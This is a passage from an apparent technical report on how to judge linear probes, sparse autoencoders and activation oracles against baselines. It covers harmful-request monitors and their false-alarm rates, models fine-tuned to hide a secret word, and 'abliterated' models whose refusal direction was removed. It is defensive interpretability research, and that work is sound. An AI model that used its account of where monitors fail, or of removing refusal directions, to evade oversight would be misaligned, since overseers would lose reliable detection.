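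Makelov and colleagues judged the dictionaries mainly by how well they could edit the model. To change a name, they subtracted the old entry and added the new one. More than 80% of the time, the model then made the same prediction as when they inserted activations from a prompt that contained the new name. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient, but this took more features. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 features or more to have a clear effect, and did no better than SAEs trained on the task with directions frozen at random values. The researchers did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better ones might close some of the gap.

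The supervised dictionary also showed that one SAE had missed information about givers' names. In one attention head, givers' and recipients' names affected the output about equally, but the SAE consistently learned features for recipients and few for givers. The dictionary's entries for recipients were slightly longer than those for givers. Removing more of the recipient entries from the activations led the SAE to learn more features for givers. This is much like the competition between truth and sycophancy, though that involved a different algorithm.

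The random directions in that experiment show that the random baseline needs as much care as the supervised ceiling. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. If a random dictionary scores 0.65, a score of 0.70 is only a small improvement, whatever the ceiling is.

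#### Concept detection in AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with supervised directions on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from automatically generated descriptions of SAE features, and GPT-4o mini wrote passages that expressed each one. Each concept had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples, including passages that used a related word in another sense.

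| Readout | Use of labels | Mean AUROC | Share of the difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Fitting | 0.942 | – |
| Linear probe | Fitting | 0.940 | >99% |
| Best SAE feature on the training set | Choosing the feature | 0.917 | 94% |
| Word counts, without activations | Fitting | 0.914 | 94% |
| SAE feature with the matching description | None | 0.695 | 44% |
| First principal component | Knowing which examples are positive | 0.652 | 34% |

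Choosing the SAE feature with labels closes about 90% of the gap between the SAE and the difference in means. So for most concepts, the dictionary contained a useful direction, but choosing by description selected the wrong one. Wu and colleagues accept that the weak SAE results partly reflect the quality of the descriptions. But choosing features this way requires labels, so someone looking for a property they cannot label would be left with the 44%.

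ReFT-r1, a supervised method that learns one direction for both detecting a concept and steering the model towards it, scored between 0.004 and 0.019 higher than the difference in means at three of the four layers, and 0.052 lower at the fourth. Taking the best supervised direction at each layer raises the reference to 0.956 and lowers the SAE's share only from 44% to 43%, so a weak reference doesn't explain the SAE's poor result. It is more worrying that a classifier that used word counts and no activations came within 0.03 of the reference.

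Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negatives to each test set, so that only about 1% of the examples were positive. They reported the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are positive) and recall (the share of positives flagged). At layer 10 of the smaller model, the SAE's F1 fell from 0.765 to 0.281. The chance level also fell, since flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data and only 0.02 at 1% positives. The SAE's gain over chance was 39% of the gain from the difference in means on balanced data and 38% at 1% positives, while the first principal component's share fell from 41% to 21%.

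#### Giving both methods the same input

Sparse probing is a mixed case. It takes a dictionary learned from unlabelled data and uses a classifier trained with labels to select and weight the dictionary's features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared these SAE probes with ordinary dense probes, mainly on Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the comparison with a different kind of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B. SAE probes appeared to have an advantage when they used each feature's highest value across all tokens. The advantage shrank when the dense probes also used several tokens through attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token.

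*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a later survey, takes this as direct evidence that how the baseline is built matters. It also argues that these results need not contradict the positive results Gallifant and colleagues reported for SAE features in 2025. The two studies used different features, classifiers and baselines, and Gallifant and colleagues' neural baseline used only the last token.

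A probe fitted to one token is a ceiling for other weighted sums of that token's activation, but not for methods that use the whole passage. An attention-pooled probe is a fairer reference for those methods, but it isn't a linear readout in the sense of this report because its token weights depend on the activations.

### Tools that describe activations in words

Some recent tools translate activations into text. One kind, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. These tools are flexible, but some are trained with labels. For example, the training data in *Activation Oracles* (2025) include seven labelled classification tasks turned into yes-or-no questions, including a task to classify whether a statement is true.

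Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, compared oracles with linear probes. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to keep one of five words secret, and asked oracles to name the word. On the copies that gave hints and had no other fine-tuning data, an oracle trained on the original model's activations named the word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for an oracle trained on a copy hiding a different word and 35% for one trained on a copy hiding the same word. Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly.

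The probe's success does not establish that the oracles missed information in the activations. Each copy hides a single word, and examples from the same copy appeared in both the training and the test folds, so a probe could succeed by recognising the copy instead of reading the word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this limitation. They also took the difference in mean activations between each copy and the original model, and checked which words the model's own output layer associated with it. The secret word ranked high when the copies gave hints, but in some settings with refusals or unrelated prompts it was close to the baseline for shuffled labels. Testing the probe on copies it had never seen would give a fairer ceiling.

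Even so, the oracle's drop from 94% to 35% doesn't depend on the probe. A different oracle had already recovered the word from the same kind of activations, which is enough to show that this one failed to extract available information.

Whether a method looks strong or weak can also depend on the task. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a decoder by Chalnev whose explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Linear probes were still better than the decoder at classifying the same activations. An explanation can be specific enough to identify an activation without stating the property of interest.

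### When a ceiling is beaten, or misleads

A recovered share above 100% usually means that the reference was weak. The cause can be a small sample, a poor layer, neglected scatter or one-sided training data. When all of the training sequences in the bash experiment were safe, the supervised probe had no malicious examples to learn from, so its performance was not a real ceiling. For such training sets, Canavan and colleagues chose the sign of the supervised probe by its AUROC, as they did for random directions.

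Labels that differ from the intended property can also make a better method look worse. Suppose human raters wrongly label 10% of statements because of a shared misconception that is itself linearly readable. A probe fitted to their labels could agree with them every time, while a readout that tracked the truth perfectly would agree 90% of the time and appear to recover 80% of the ceiling. If someone later corrected the test labels, the readout would score 100% and the probe 90%, which would raise the recovered share to 125%. The ceiling is therefore least reliable on questions that raters get wrong, which are the questions methods without labels are meant for.

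A confound is harder to notice when the supervised probe and the unlabelled method can both read it, because their scores then agree. In the bash data, 58% of the safe sequences contained at least one command written by a weaker model, and none of the malicious ones did. A readout that detected only this difference would rank a malicious sequence above a safe one in 58% of pairs and tie in the other 42%, which gives an AUROC of 0.79. Almost every method scored lower than that with mostly safe training data. If a supervised probe and an unlabelled method both relied on this difference, the recovered share would be close to 100% even though neither had detected malice.

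## What a high score shows about the model

A high held-out score shows that some weighted sum of the activations separates the positive examples from the negative ones. It does not by itself show that the model represents the labelled property or acts on it, though researchers often conclude both. In the bash data, for example, a readout could score well by recognising commands from a weaker model. Even when a readout tracks the right property, the model may not use that property.

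### Why chance is a weak baseline

The AUROC can be well above 0.5 even if the model learned nothing about the property in training. A model computes its activations from its input, so if the input reveals the label, some of that information will reach the activations.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use a known result about random networks to show how far this can go. Let z(x) be the value of the property for input x, and let ψ(x; ω) be the output of one unit with random weights ω. Assume that z is an average over all possible random units, each multiplied by some coefficient β(ω):

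z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ(x; ω)]

Many smooth functions of the input have this form. Now draw d units independently and use the readout

ẑ(x) = (1/d) × [β(ω₁) ψ(x; ω₁) + … + β(ω_d) ψ(x; ω_d)]

This is a weighted sum of the network's outputs. Each term has mean z(x), so the readout is right on average. If no unit's output is larger than K and the average of β² is at most R², each term has a variance of at most K²R², and therefore

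E[(ẑ(x) − z(x))²] ≤ K²R²/d

The error shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider, even without training. But for a complicated property, such as whether a statement is true, R could be so large that no realistic width is enough. The result also guarantees only that good weights exist, and a few hundred labelled examples may not be enough to find them. So researchers have to measure the right baseline for a given experiment instead of calculating it from the formula.

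### Untrained networks

The most direct measurement is to fit the same probe to a network with the same architecture but random weights. Alain and Bengio's test on handwritten digits was an early example.

Kutluozen and colleagues compared pretrained and untrained versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels. They drew cartoon scenes containing people and animals and fitted linear readouts to predict 12 position coordinates. They scored the readouts by R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain, which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The readouts scored 0.88 on the pretrained network and 0.33 on the untrained one.

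The untrained network's score depended heavily on the fitting procedure. The 0.33 came from a fixed penalty on large weights, which lowers the untrained network's score more because its activations vary less. With the penalty chosen by cross-validation, the untrained network scored 0.66, and the pretrained network scored about 1.4 times as high instead of 2.7 times. Like any fitted score, a baseline is only a lower bound on what its features allow, and a carelessly fitted baseline makes the trained model's advantage look larger than it is.

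In an extreme case simulated by Kutluozen and colleagues, the inputs depended on two hidden numbers. The researchers compared a network trained to report those numbers with one left at its random starting weights. When the networks had 1,024 units, linear readouts recovered both numbers from either network with an R² of 1.000.

The two networks still differed in how much of their activity the hidden numbers explained. When training included a penalty on large weights, a linear function of the two numbers explained over 99% of the variance in the trained network's activations, but only about 20% in the random network's. For DINOv3, a linear function of the position coordinates explained 18% of the variance with pretraining and 2% without.

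With a yes-or-no label, this share of variance depends on the difference in means:

share = p₊p₋|Δ|² / (tr(Σ) + p₊p₋|Δ|²)

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the within-class variances of all components. In the earlier two-component example with Δ = (2, 1) and variances of 16 and 0.25, the share is 1.25/17.5, or about 7% for balanced classes, even though the best readout has an AUROC of 0.93. So a property can be easy to read while accounting for very little of what varies in the activations. The share depends on units in the same way as the difference in means does, and a small one doesn't show that the property is unimportant to the model.

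These measurements all come from vision models and simulations, so they don't show how well harmfulness or deception could be read linearly from an untrained language model's activations. That probably depends on how well individual words predict the label.

### Words and names

The words in a text often provide a lot of information about the property, as the word-count classifier in AxBench showed. But word counts are a fairly weak baseline because they treat "agony" and "ache" as unrelated.

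Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated four published probing analyses with static word vectors in place of a language model's activations. Each word has one fixed vector, a list of numbers learned from the words that tend to appear near it. A sentence or a name gets the average of its words' vectors, so word order and context have no effect.

A "pain axis" is the difference in mean activations between sentences describing pain and matched control sentences, computed after removing the main directions in which the controls vary. The original researchers found this axis in 25 language models, with held-out AUROCs from 0.91 to 1.00. Counting pain-related keywords gives only about 0.73, which an independent review cited as evidence that the separation was not lexical. Static vectors reached 0.85 to 0.88.

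Barenholtz also analyzed emotions. The original researchers had told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters feeling a given emotion without using the word for it or a direct synonym. Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used stories that a smaller model had written to the same instructions. The stories could still contain other words that tend to appear around the emotion's name, and static vectors distinguished each of 12 emotions from the others with an average AUROC between 0.84 and 0.88. A direction made from the vector for the emotion's name, without any stories, reached 0.75 to 0.80.

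The language models still had some advantages over static vectors. Static vectors separated pain from intense positive experiences only weakly, with AUROCs around 0.7, while the original researchers reported that all 25 language models separated them. But static vectors give only a lower bound on how well word associations can do. A method that took more account of how words combine might score higher without representing pain in any stronger sense.

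Averaging word vectors cannot show which person or place a name refers to, so Barenholtz also used vectors trained on Wikipedia links, with one vector for each article. These predicted year of death with an R² of 0.80, against 0.82 for Llama-2-7B. The comparison favors the static vectors, because each is already tied to a specific person, while the language model has to identify the person from the name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which supplied the names in the dataset. The result shows that fixed associations are enough for this score once the person's identity is known.

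### Metadata

Sometimes the design of the experiment predicts the label. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu et al. (2026) gave models contradictory instructions. For example, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) might ask for JSON while the user asks for plain English. They then probed the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction the model would follow.

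For Llama-3.1-8B, LDA reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.50, and a control with shuffled labels scored close to that. But the researchers got 0.80 from a metadata classifier, which they trained without activations on four facts about each prompt: which pair of instructions it used, how the system prompt was worded, how the user's request was worded, and which instruction was in the system prompt.

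The difference-in-means probe reached 0.81, which is barely better than predicting from metadata about which prompt the researchers had written, although it looks reasonably good compared with chance. The two other models gave similar results. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe reached 0.74 and metadata 0.75, and in gpt-oss-20b both reached 0.77.

I suspect that 0.80 is too low a baseline, because the metadata classifier adds up the contributions of the four facts and can't capture how they interact. For example, a model that always answers in English and plain text would follow the system prompt in an English–Spanish conflict only when the system prompt asks for English, and in a JSON–plain text conflict only when it asks for plain text. The benchmark codes English and JSON as the first option in their pairs, so the outcome depends on an exclusive-or of the pair and the order. An additive classifier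 would be at chance on these prompts, while a table listing each combination of pair and order would be right every time.

A linear probe may well be able to read the combination from the activations. Some of the 17 points between 0.80 and 0.97 may therefore reflect the model's fixed preferences about format and language rather than a general signal about who should win. Tests of transfer also suggest this. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes fitted to one category of instruction averaged 0.68 within that category and 0.50 on the others.

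### Subtracting the baseline

The table below shows how much of each score is left after subtracting the score expected from guessing, and after subtracting a measured baseline. The first two rows use balanced accuracy and the others use R².

| Target and readout | Score | Baseline | Gain over guessing | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which instruction wins, LDA | 0.97 | Metadata, 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
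| Which instruction wins, difference in means | 0.81 | Metadata, 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Latitude of places, Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | Averaged word vectors, 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Latitude of places, Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | Article vectors, 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Year of death, Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | Article vectors, 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Object positions, DINOv3 | 0.88 | Untrained network, 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

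Comparison with an untrained network shows how much of the probe's score comes from the model's training. Word vectors show how much comes from reading the words in context, and metadata shows how much comes from anything beyond the design of the experiment. For latitude, changing the baseline reduces the gain from 0.41 to 0.10 with the same model and probe.

A small gain over the word baseline doesn't show that the model lacks the property. If the word "pain" appears in every painful sentence and no others, the baseline scores 1.00 and no probe can beat it, even on a model that represents pain perfectly. Such a dataset can't show whether a probe is detecting the property or only the word. Gains near the maximum score can also look small when they remove most of the errors. For example, going from 0.80 to 0.97 removes 85% of them.

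A more informative comparison fits one readout to the baseline features alone and another to the baseline features and the activations together. With b for the baseline features, and in the notation of usable information introduced earlier, the gain is

H_V(Y | b) − H_V(Y | b, h)

which measures how much the activations add for someone who already has the baseline.

Barenholtz removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the static word vectors. The removed part made up a third or less of the variance, but the R² for latitude dropped from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions made almost no difference.

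The other solution is to design the dataset so that the baseline fails. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which someone shares something they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions end with the same words, and only an earlier clause shows which response the person wants. Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each intention and tested each probe on phrasings left out of its training. A word-count baseline scored 0.48, while a linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.74 at layer 6 and 1.00 at layer 24. In a control where the wording gave the intention away, the probe scored 1.00 at every layer, so a perfect score alone does not show that a probe reads more than the words.

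Word counts are bound to do poorly on new phrasings, however, because the words are different. Static vectors might transfer better, as they did for pain, so the gap between 0.48 and 1.00 probably overestimates what the model adds. The same check is worth running on features that carry no meaning, such as punctuation in datasets of harmful requests.

### Decodable and used information

A probe that passes all of these controls shows that the activations contain the property in linear form, but not whether the model uses the property in its computation.

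Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, propose a way to measure separately what a model's activations contain and what the model does with them. They were studying membership, meaning whether a text was in a model's training data. An ordinary probe predicted membership with an AUROC of up to 0.78 on one set of passages, better than a baseline that used only the text. To find out which of the two changes with training, they switched from predicting membership to predicting the text's next token.

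At each position, let y be the token that actually comes next and h the activation at layer ℓ. The loss of a predictor is −log of the probability that it gives to y. Dai and colleagues compare three predictors. A null predictor ignores h and uses only how often each token occurs. A linear probe is fitted to predict y from h. The third predictor, known as the logit lens, passes h straight to the model's own final normalisation and output weights, skipping the layers in between. Averaging over positions gives

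decodable information: D(ℓ) = average of (null loss − probe loss)

used information: U(ℓ) = average of (null loss − logit-lens loss)

gap: G(ℓ) = D(ℓ) − U(ℓ)

For example, suppose the null predictor assigns the correct token a probability of 0.01, the probe assigns it 0.20 and the logit lens assigns it 0.05. Their losses are 4.61, 1.61 and 3.00 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). D is then 3.00, U is 1.61 and G is 1.39.

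D estimates the usable information for linear predictors, and it is a lower bound because the probe may not be the best one. The name "used information" for U can mislead, because U measures how well the output weights could read the activation if the model stopped at layer ℓ. Later layers can still use information that the output weights cannot yet read, so a low U at an early layer doesn't mean that the information goes unused. Dai and colleagues found U below zero in early layers, where activations are not yet in a form that the output weights can read. They therefore focus more on how training changes U than on its absolute value.

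The main experiment used competition mathematics problems to compare members with non-members before and after further training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the members' text raised both D and U more for members than for non-members. A reinforcement-learning method that rewards the model for reconstructing the text mainly changed U. At the last layer, it left members with an advantage of 0.18 nats on one dataset and 0.20 on the other, without a comparable shift in D. So a linear probe's score can stay about the same while the model's use of the information changes.

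### Directions that detect but do not steer

To test directly whether the model uses the property, researchers change the activations and observe the output. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model generates text. In ablation, they remove a direction from the activations or replace an activation with an uninformative value.

The difference in means, Δ, seems like a natural direction to add when steering a model. Suppose the model's behaviour, such as its tendency to refuse, is determined by a weighted sum of the activation, r = g·h + c. The average of r then differs between the classes by g·Δ. Adding Δ to any activation changes r by the same amount, so it should reproduce the natural difference in behaviour. Adding the LDA weights isn't guaranteed to do this, because they are designed for reading the property and don't describe how activations change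 with it.

In practice, adding the difference in means can have the opposite of the intended effect. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, a preprint from the company Alomana, asked Gemma 2-2B about real entities and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model made up an answer for about 70% of the invented entities, yet its activations separated real from invented entities with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards. When the researchers added the difference in means to make the model more cautious, it refused less often and fabricated more.

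Galeone and colleagues report a perfect AUROC for the difference in means itself, but their methods section describes scoring detection with logistic regression on the same activations, so the figure may belong to logistic regression. The figure should also be compared with a baseline that uses only the name. The length of the name's input vector, before the first layer, classified 83% of the entities correctly. They argue against a superficial explanation because the model also distinguishes obscure real entities from famous ones, but obscure names also tend to be rarer words.

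The difference in means had a cosine of −0.06 with a direction that promotes refusal, which the researchers built by subtracting the model's output weights for words like "Yes" from those for words like "cannot". A detection direction built from output weights in the same way had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction. The researchers considered using such cosines to test whether a behaviour can be steered, but later rejected the idea. Two of their directions both detected invented entities almost perfectly but had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so there is no single detection direction to compare with the refusal direction.

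Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a similar result with LDA. On four pairs of conflicting instructions, LDA separated the outcomes best, but steering along its direction raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt only from 0.132 to 0.156. Steering along the average of four logistic-regression directions, one fitted for each pair, raised it to 0.530. They did not try steering with the difference in means.

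Kwon's study of intentions appears to favour logistic regression over the difference in means. When a user wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B gave it 65% of the time by default and otherwise gave unrequested feedback. Adding the logistic-regression direction at layer 30 raised the figure to 98%, while adding the difference in means at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate, did not help.

The direction and the layer changed together, and Kwon says the experiment does not show which mattered. Another result in the paper suggests it was the layer. When Kwon steered at several depths, the model respected the wish 67% of the time at layer 24 and 100% at layer 28. If that sweep used the logistic direction, as the main steering results did, the logistic direction also failed at layer 24. The difference in means might have worked at layer 30.

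### When the difference in means does both

A difference in means can also both classify inputs and change the model's behavior. In the best-known example, recounted by Galeone and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts separated the two kinds of prompt, and that deleting this direction from the activations stopped chat models from refusing requests. For Marks and Tegmark's truth directions, the difference in means also classified statements and shifted the model's answers.

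We would expect the refusal result from the argument about g·Δ. Chat models mostly refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so the two classes differ in the model's behaviour as well as in harmfulness, and Δ includes whatever drives refusal. For the same reason, the experiment alone can't show whether the direction represents that a request is harmful or that the model is about to refuse it. In the experiments on invented entities and intentions, the labels matched the model's behaviour much less closely.

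### What a failed intervention leaves open

Adding a direction to a model's activations may not change its behavior, because the effects of the direction's components can cancel. Suppose that a model's tendency to refuse is r = h₁ − h₂, and that an invented entity raises both components by 1. The first might encode that the entity is unfamiliar, and the second might make the model more likely to copy the unfamiliar name into its answer. The difference in means between invented and real entities is then (1, 1), which separates the two classes perfectly if nothing else varies. Adding it to the activations changes r by 1 − 1 = 0. But the model does use h₁, since adding (1, 0) would raise r by 1.

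Galeone and colleagues found that Gemma strongly tends to copy names at the output, so a similar cancellation may have happened there. It can't be the whole explanation, because a perfect cancellation would have left the refusal rate unchanged, but it fell.

An intervention can also come too late, after other parts of the network have read the property at an earlier layer or token. Or it can be too small. If the model refuses only when r exceeds 10 and r is 4, adding 3 doesn't visibly change the answer, although it may raise the probability of a refusal. After an ablation, the model may read the property from a second copy, as a refitted probe can.

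Llama-3.2-1B shows why a direction's failure is weak evidence about a model. Its detection and refusal directions had a cosine of 0.20, not much higher than Gemma's, yet it refused questions about every invented entity while answering questions about real ones. Some information about whether an entity existed must have reached its output. Galeone and colleagues conclude that this information took a route their directions do not capture. The same could be true of information that Gemma uses in other situations.

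### What a successful intervention adds

If steering works, it shows that the output is sensitive to the steered direction at the strength used, which a probe's score cannot show. Whether it also shows that the model normally relies on the property depends on the controls.

Pushing a model's activations far enough in almost any direction will change its output. In one setting that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried, the model seemed to follow the system prompt 27.6% of the time, but 98.3% of its responses were repetitive loops that happened to satisfy the automatic check. The researchers therefore counted only coherent responses.

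A large enough push in any direction can change a model's behaviour, so the usual control is to steer with random directions of the same length. Kwon measured how many of 24 responses changed between steering towards criticism and steering towards recognition. In Qwen2.5-3B, the net change was 14 for the learned direction, and none of 48 random directions exceeded 13. The result is statistically significant, but the margin is narrow. For another pair of intentions, wanting support and wanting help, a probe could read the difference, but random directions changed the behaviour as much as the learned one did, which Kwon reports as a null result.

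Steering can also change more than the property. In two Qwen models, steering with the direction that stopped unwanted feedback also reduced explicitly requested feedback, from 77% to 7% in one model and from 80% to 12% in the other. Kwon argues that the direction still represents intention because its cosine with a direction for giving feedback is only about 0.1. But two nearly perfect detectors of the same property can be almost at right angles, so a low cosine is not strong evidence that two directions represent different things.

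Ablation has a similar problem. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied how small models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It measured the model's preference for the correct name as Mary's score minus John's, before the model turns the scores into probabilities. In a fully trained model, this preference was 3.79. It fell to −0.333 when the activations at the second "John" were replaced with activations from a sentence that had a different name there, and to −0.336 when they were replaced with random vectors of the same length. The model needs something at that position, but the information in the replacement made almost no difference, so the experiment can't show which property the model was reading.

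Their next, more specific experiment used a model from early in training, when it was still more likely to output the repeated name. They selected some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and changed only what these heads received from the first mention of the repeated name, substituting the other name. The heads' contribution to the output shifted from the original name towards the substituted one. A random disturbance would not be expected to favour that particular name. Emneby and colleagues' swaps of birth years follow the same logic. The equivalent for a property like harmfulness is to predict which behaviours should change and which should stay the same, then change only the part of the activation that supposedly represents it, by an amount that occurs naturally.

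## How far the bounds carry for harmful requests

Harmful requests are a favourable case for linear readouts because public datasets contain thousands of labelled prompts and chat models are trained to respond differently to harmful and harmless ones. Published scores are therefore high, but they vary a lot with the choice of harmless prompts, the token position and how many false alarms are acceptable.

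### Twelve small models

In the single-author preprint *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (April 2026), Llorente-Saguer looked for a harm direction in 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3), with three versions of each: the base model, the instruction-tuned chat model, and an "abliterated" version, whose makers had removed the refusal direction from its weights.

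Each direction was fitted on 100 prompts from AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful instructions, and 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Another 50 of each were used to choose the layer. The evaluation set had 670 harmful prompts: 370 from AdvBench and 300 from HarmBench and JailbreakBench. It also had 750 harmless prompts: 500 from Alpaca and 250 from XSTest, whose safe prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a Python process. HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest were not used for fitting, so the overall result combines performance on held-out prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca with transfer to new datasets.

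The main analysis used max-pooling, which takes each component's largest value across the prompt's tokens. The results therefore apply to the best linear readout of these pooled vectors, which is not a linear readout of any one activation.

The difference in means averaged an AUROC of 0.975 and a TPR of 0.706 at 1% FPR. A second direction started from the difference in means and climbed a smooth stand-in for the AUROC on the fitting examples:

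U(w) = average of σ(w·(h₊ − h₋)) over all positive–negative pairs

This optimised direction reached 0.982 and 0.797. Llorente-Saguer attributes the 0.982 to the difference in means in the list of contributions, but to the optimised direction in the results section. The paper also labels the difference in means "LDA", although the calculation doesn't correct for scatter. Both slips make the difference in means look closer to the best linear readout than it was in the experiment.

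On this population, the linear optimum's AUROC is at most about 0.02 above that of the optimised direction. The best TPR is much less tightly bounded and could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1. In the Qwen2.5 base model, switching from the difference in means to the optimised direction raised the AUROC by only 0.013 but the TPR by 0.179. In the Llama-3.2 chat model, the switch changed neither. This doesn't show that the difference in means is optimal there, because with 100 examples per class it probably ranks nearly all the fitting pairs correctly, which leaves the optimiser with almost no gradient to follow.

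### What else separates the datasets

Every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop, but only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts end in punctuation. A classifier using only final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99 on the raw data. Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation before extracting activations, because a supervised reference could otherwise have scored 0.99 without detecting harm.

The datasets may still differ in other ways. The baselines included perplexity (how poorly the model predicts the prompt's tokens) and a random direction, but no classifier that used only the words. In one model, the random direction scored 0.741, with its sign chosen on the evaluation set. Max-pooling may partly explain this score, since a longer prompt gives every component more chances to reach a high value, which makes the projection onto almost any direction depend partly on length.

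The optimised direction also separated harmful HarmBench prompts from XSTest prompts better (AUROC 0.979) than from plain Alpaca prompts (0.961), which is odd because XSTest was designed to be difficult. Many XSTest prompts are questions, and the paper's dataset table lists no XSTest prompts with punctuation removed. If the question marks stayed in, they could have made the XSTest prompts easier to separate.

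AdvBench, the source used for fitting, also raises the average TPR. With Alpaca as the harmless class, the optimised direction detected 87% of AdvBench prompts at 1% FPR but only 60% of HarmBench and 65% of JailbreakBench. Most requests a monitor checks will come from sources its builders never sampled, so the lower figures are a better guide to its performance.

### One harmful request in 10,000

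Neither AUROC nor TPR at 1% FPR depends on how rare harmful requests are, but the value of an alarm does. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor uses the optimised direction. A million requests then include 100 harmful and 999,900 harmless ones. The monitor catches about 80 of the harmful requests and also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so the share of alarms that are true is

80 / (80 + 9,999) ≈ 0.8%

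The table gives the same calculation for the difference in means and for three separate safety classifiers, which Llorente-Saguer ran on the same prompts.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | True alarms at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.975 | 0.706 | 0.70% |
| Optimised direction | 0.982 | 0.797 | 0.79% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) | 0.939 | 0.304 | 0.30% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.994 | 0.932 | 0.92% |
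| WildGuard (7 billion) | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.99% |

Even if a detector caught every harmful request, only 1% of its alarms would be true, because the false alarms limit that share. The detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.008%, or 80 false alarms per million harmless requests, for half of its alarms to be true. An evaluation with 750 harmless prompts can't measure a rate that low, since even its 1% threshold depends on only seven or eight prompts. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was below 0.008%, a detector would have to process more than 37,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

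The direction could still work as a first filter. A flagged request is about 80 times as likely to be harmful as a random one. Scoring a request adds about 4 milliseconds to a model run that happens anyway, while a separate classifier takes 50 to 90 milliseconds. The slower classifier would then need to check only about 1% of the traffic.

### One prompt, two directions

Llorente-Saguer also wrapped the prompts in each chat model's template, the fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins, and read the activation at the last token. On the four chat models, the optimised direction's TPR was 0.813 with max-pooled raw prompts and 0.908 with the template. The lower score therefore reflects one extraction protocol and is not an upper bound on what a linear readout could get from these models.

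The two ways of pooling also gave different directions. With the template in place for both, the optimised direction from max-pooling lay on average 73° from the difference in means at the last token. The cosine of that angle is 0.29, about ten times the typical value for two random directions in a space of this dimension, so the directions are related but far from interchangeable. Each still had an AUROC of at least 0.906 on the other's activations. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the max-pooled vectors and refitted, the AUROC changed by at most 0.020. Llorente-Saguer concludes that probing finds a protocol-specific direction, but leaves open whether the two directions reflect one feature or two.

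Deleting a protocol's own difference in means had a much larger effect. The refitted direction then averaged an AUROC of 0.598 with max-pooled raw prompts and 0.780 with the last token. Llorente-Saguer takes this as evidence that the harm signal is concentrated along one direction, but deleting the difference in means can cause such a drop even if there are several features.

The refit scores may also be too low. After the deletion, the difference in means is zero apart from rounding error, so if the optimiser again started from that difference, it started in an arbitrary direction. Two tables in the paper report the same last-token test for Llama-3.2, but one gives a refit score of 0.813 and the other 0.601. These scores are best read as lower bounds on what the deletion left behind.

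The clearest failure of the difference in means was in Qwen2.5. In all three versions, it fell below 0.80 at layers 2 to 20 with max-pooled raw prompts, and so did the optimised direction. A score based on angle stayed above 0.95:

angle = arccos(w·h / |h|), with w of length 1

Dividing by |h| removes differences in overall length, which a weighted sum cannot do. Treating the difference in means as the ceiling at these layers would therefore have underestimated how much could be read from the vectors. The comparison did not include true LDA or logistic regression, so it is unclear whether a linear readout could have matched the angle.

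The low scores depend on more than the layer. At layer 12 of the Qwen2.5 chat model, the difference in means scored 0.990 at the last token of the templated prompt. In another table, the optimised direction scored 0.968 at that layer even with max-pooled raw prompts. This conflicts with the reported dip unless the pooling differed.

### Reusing a probe on a successor model

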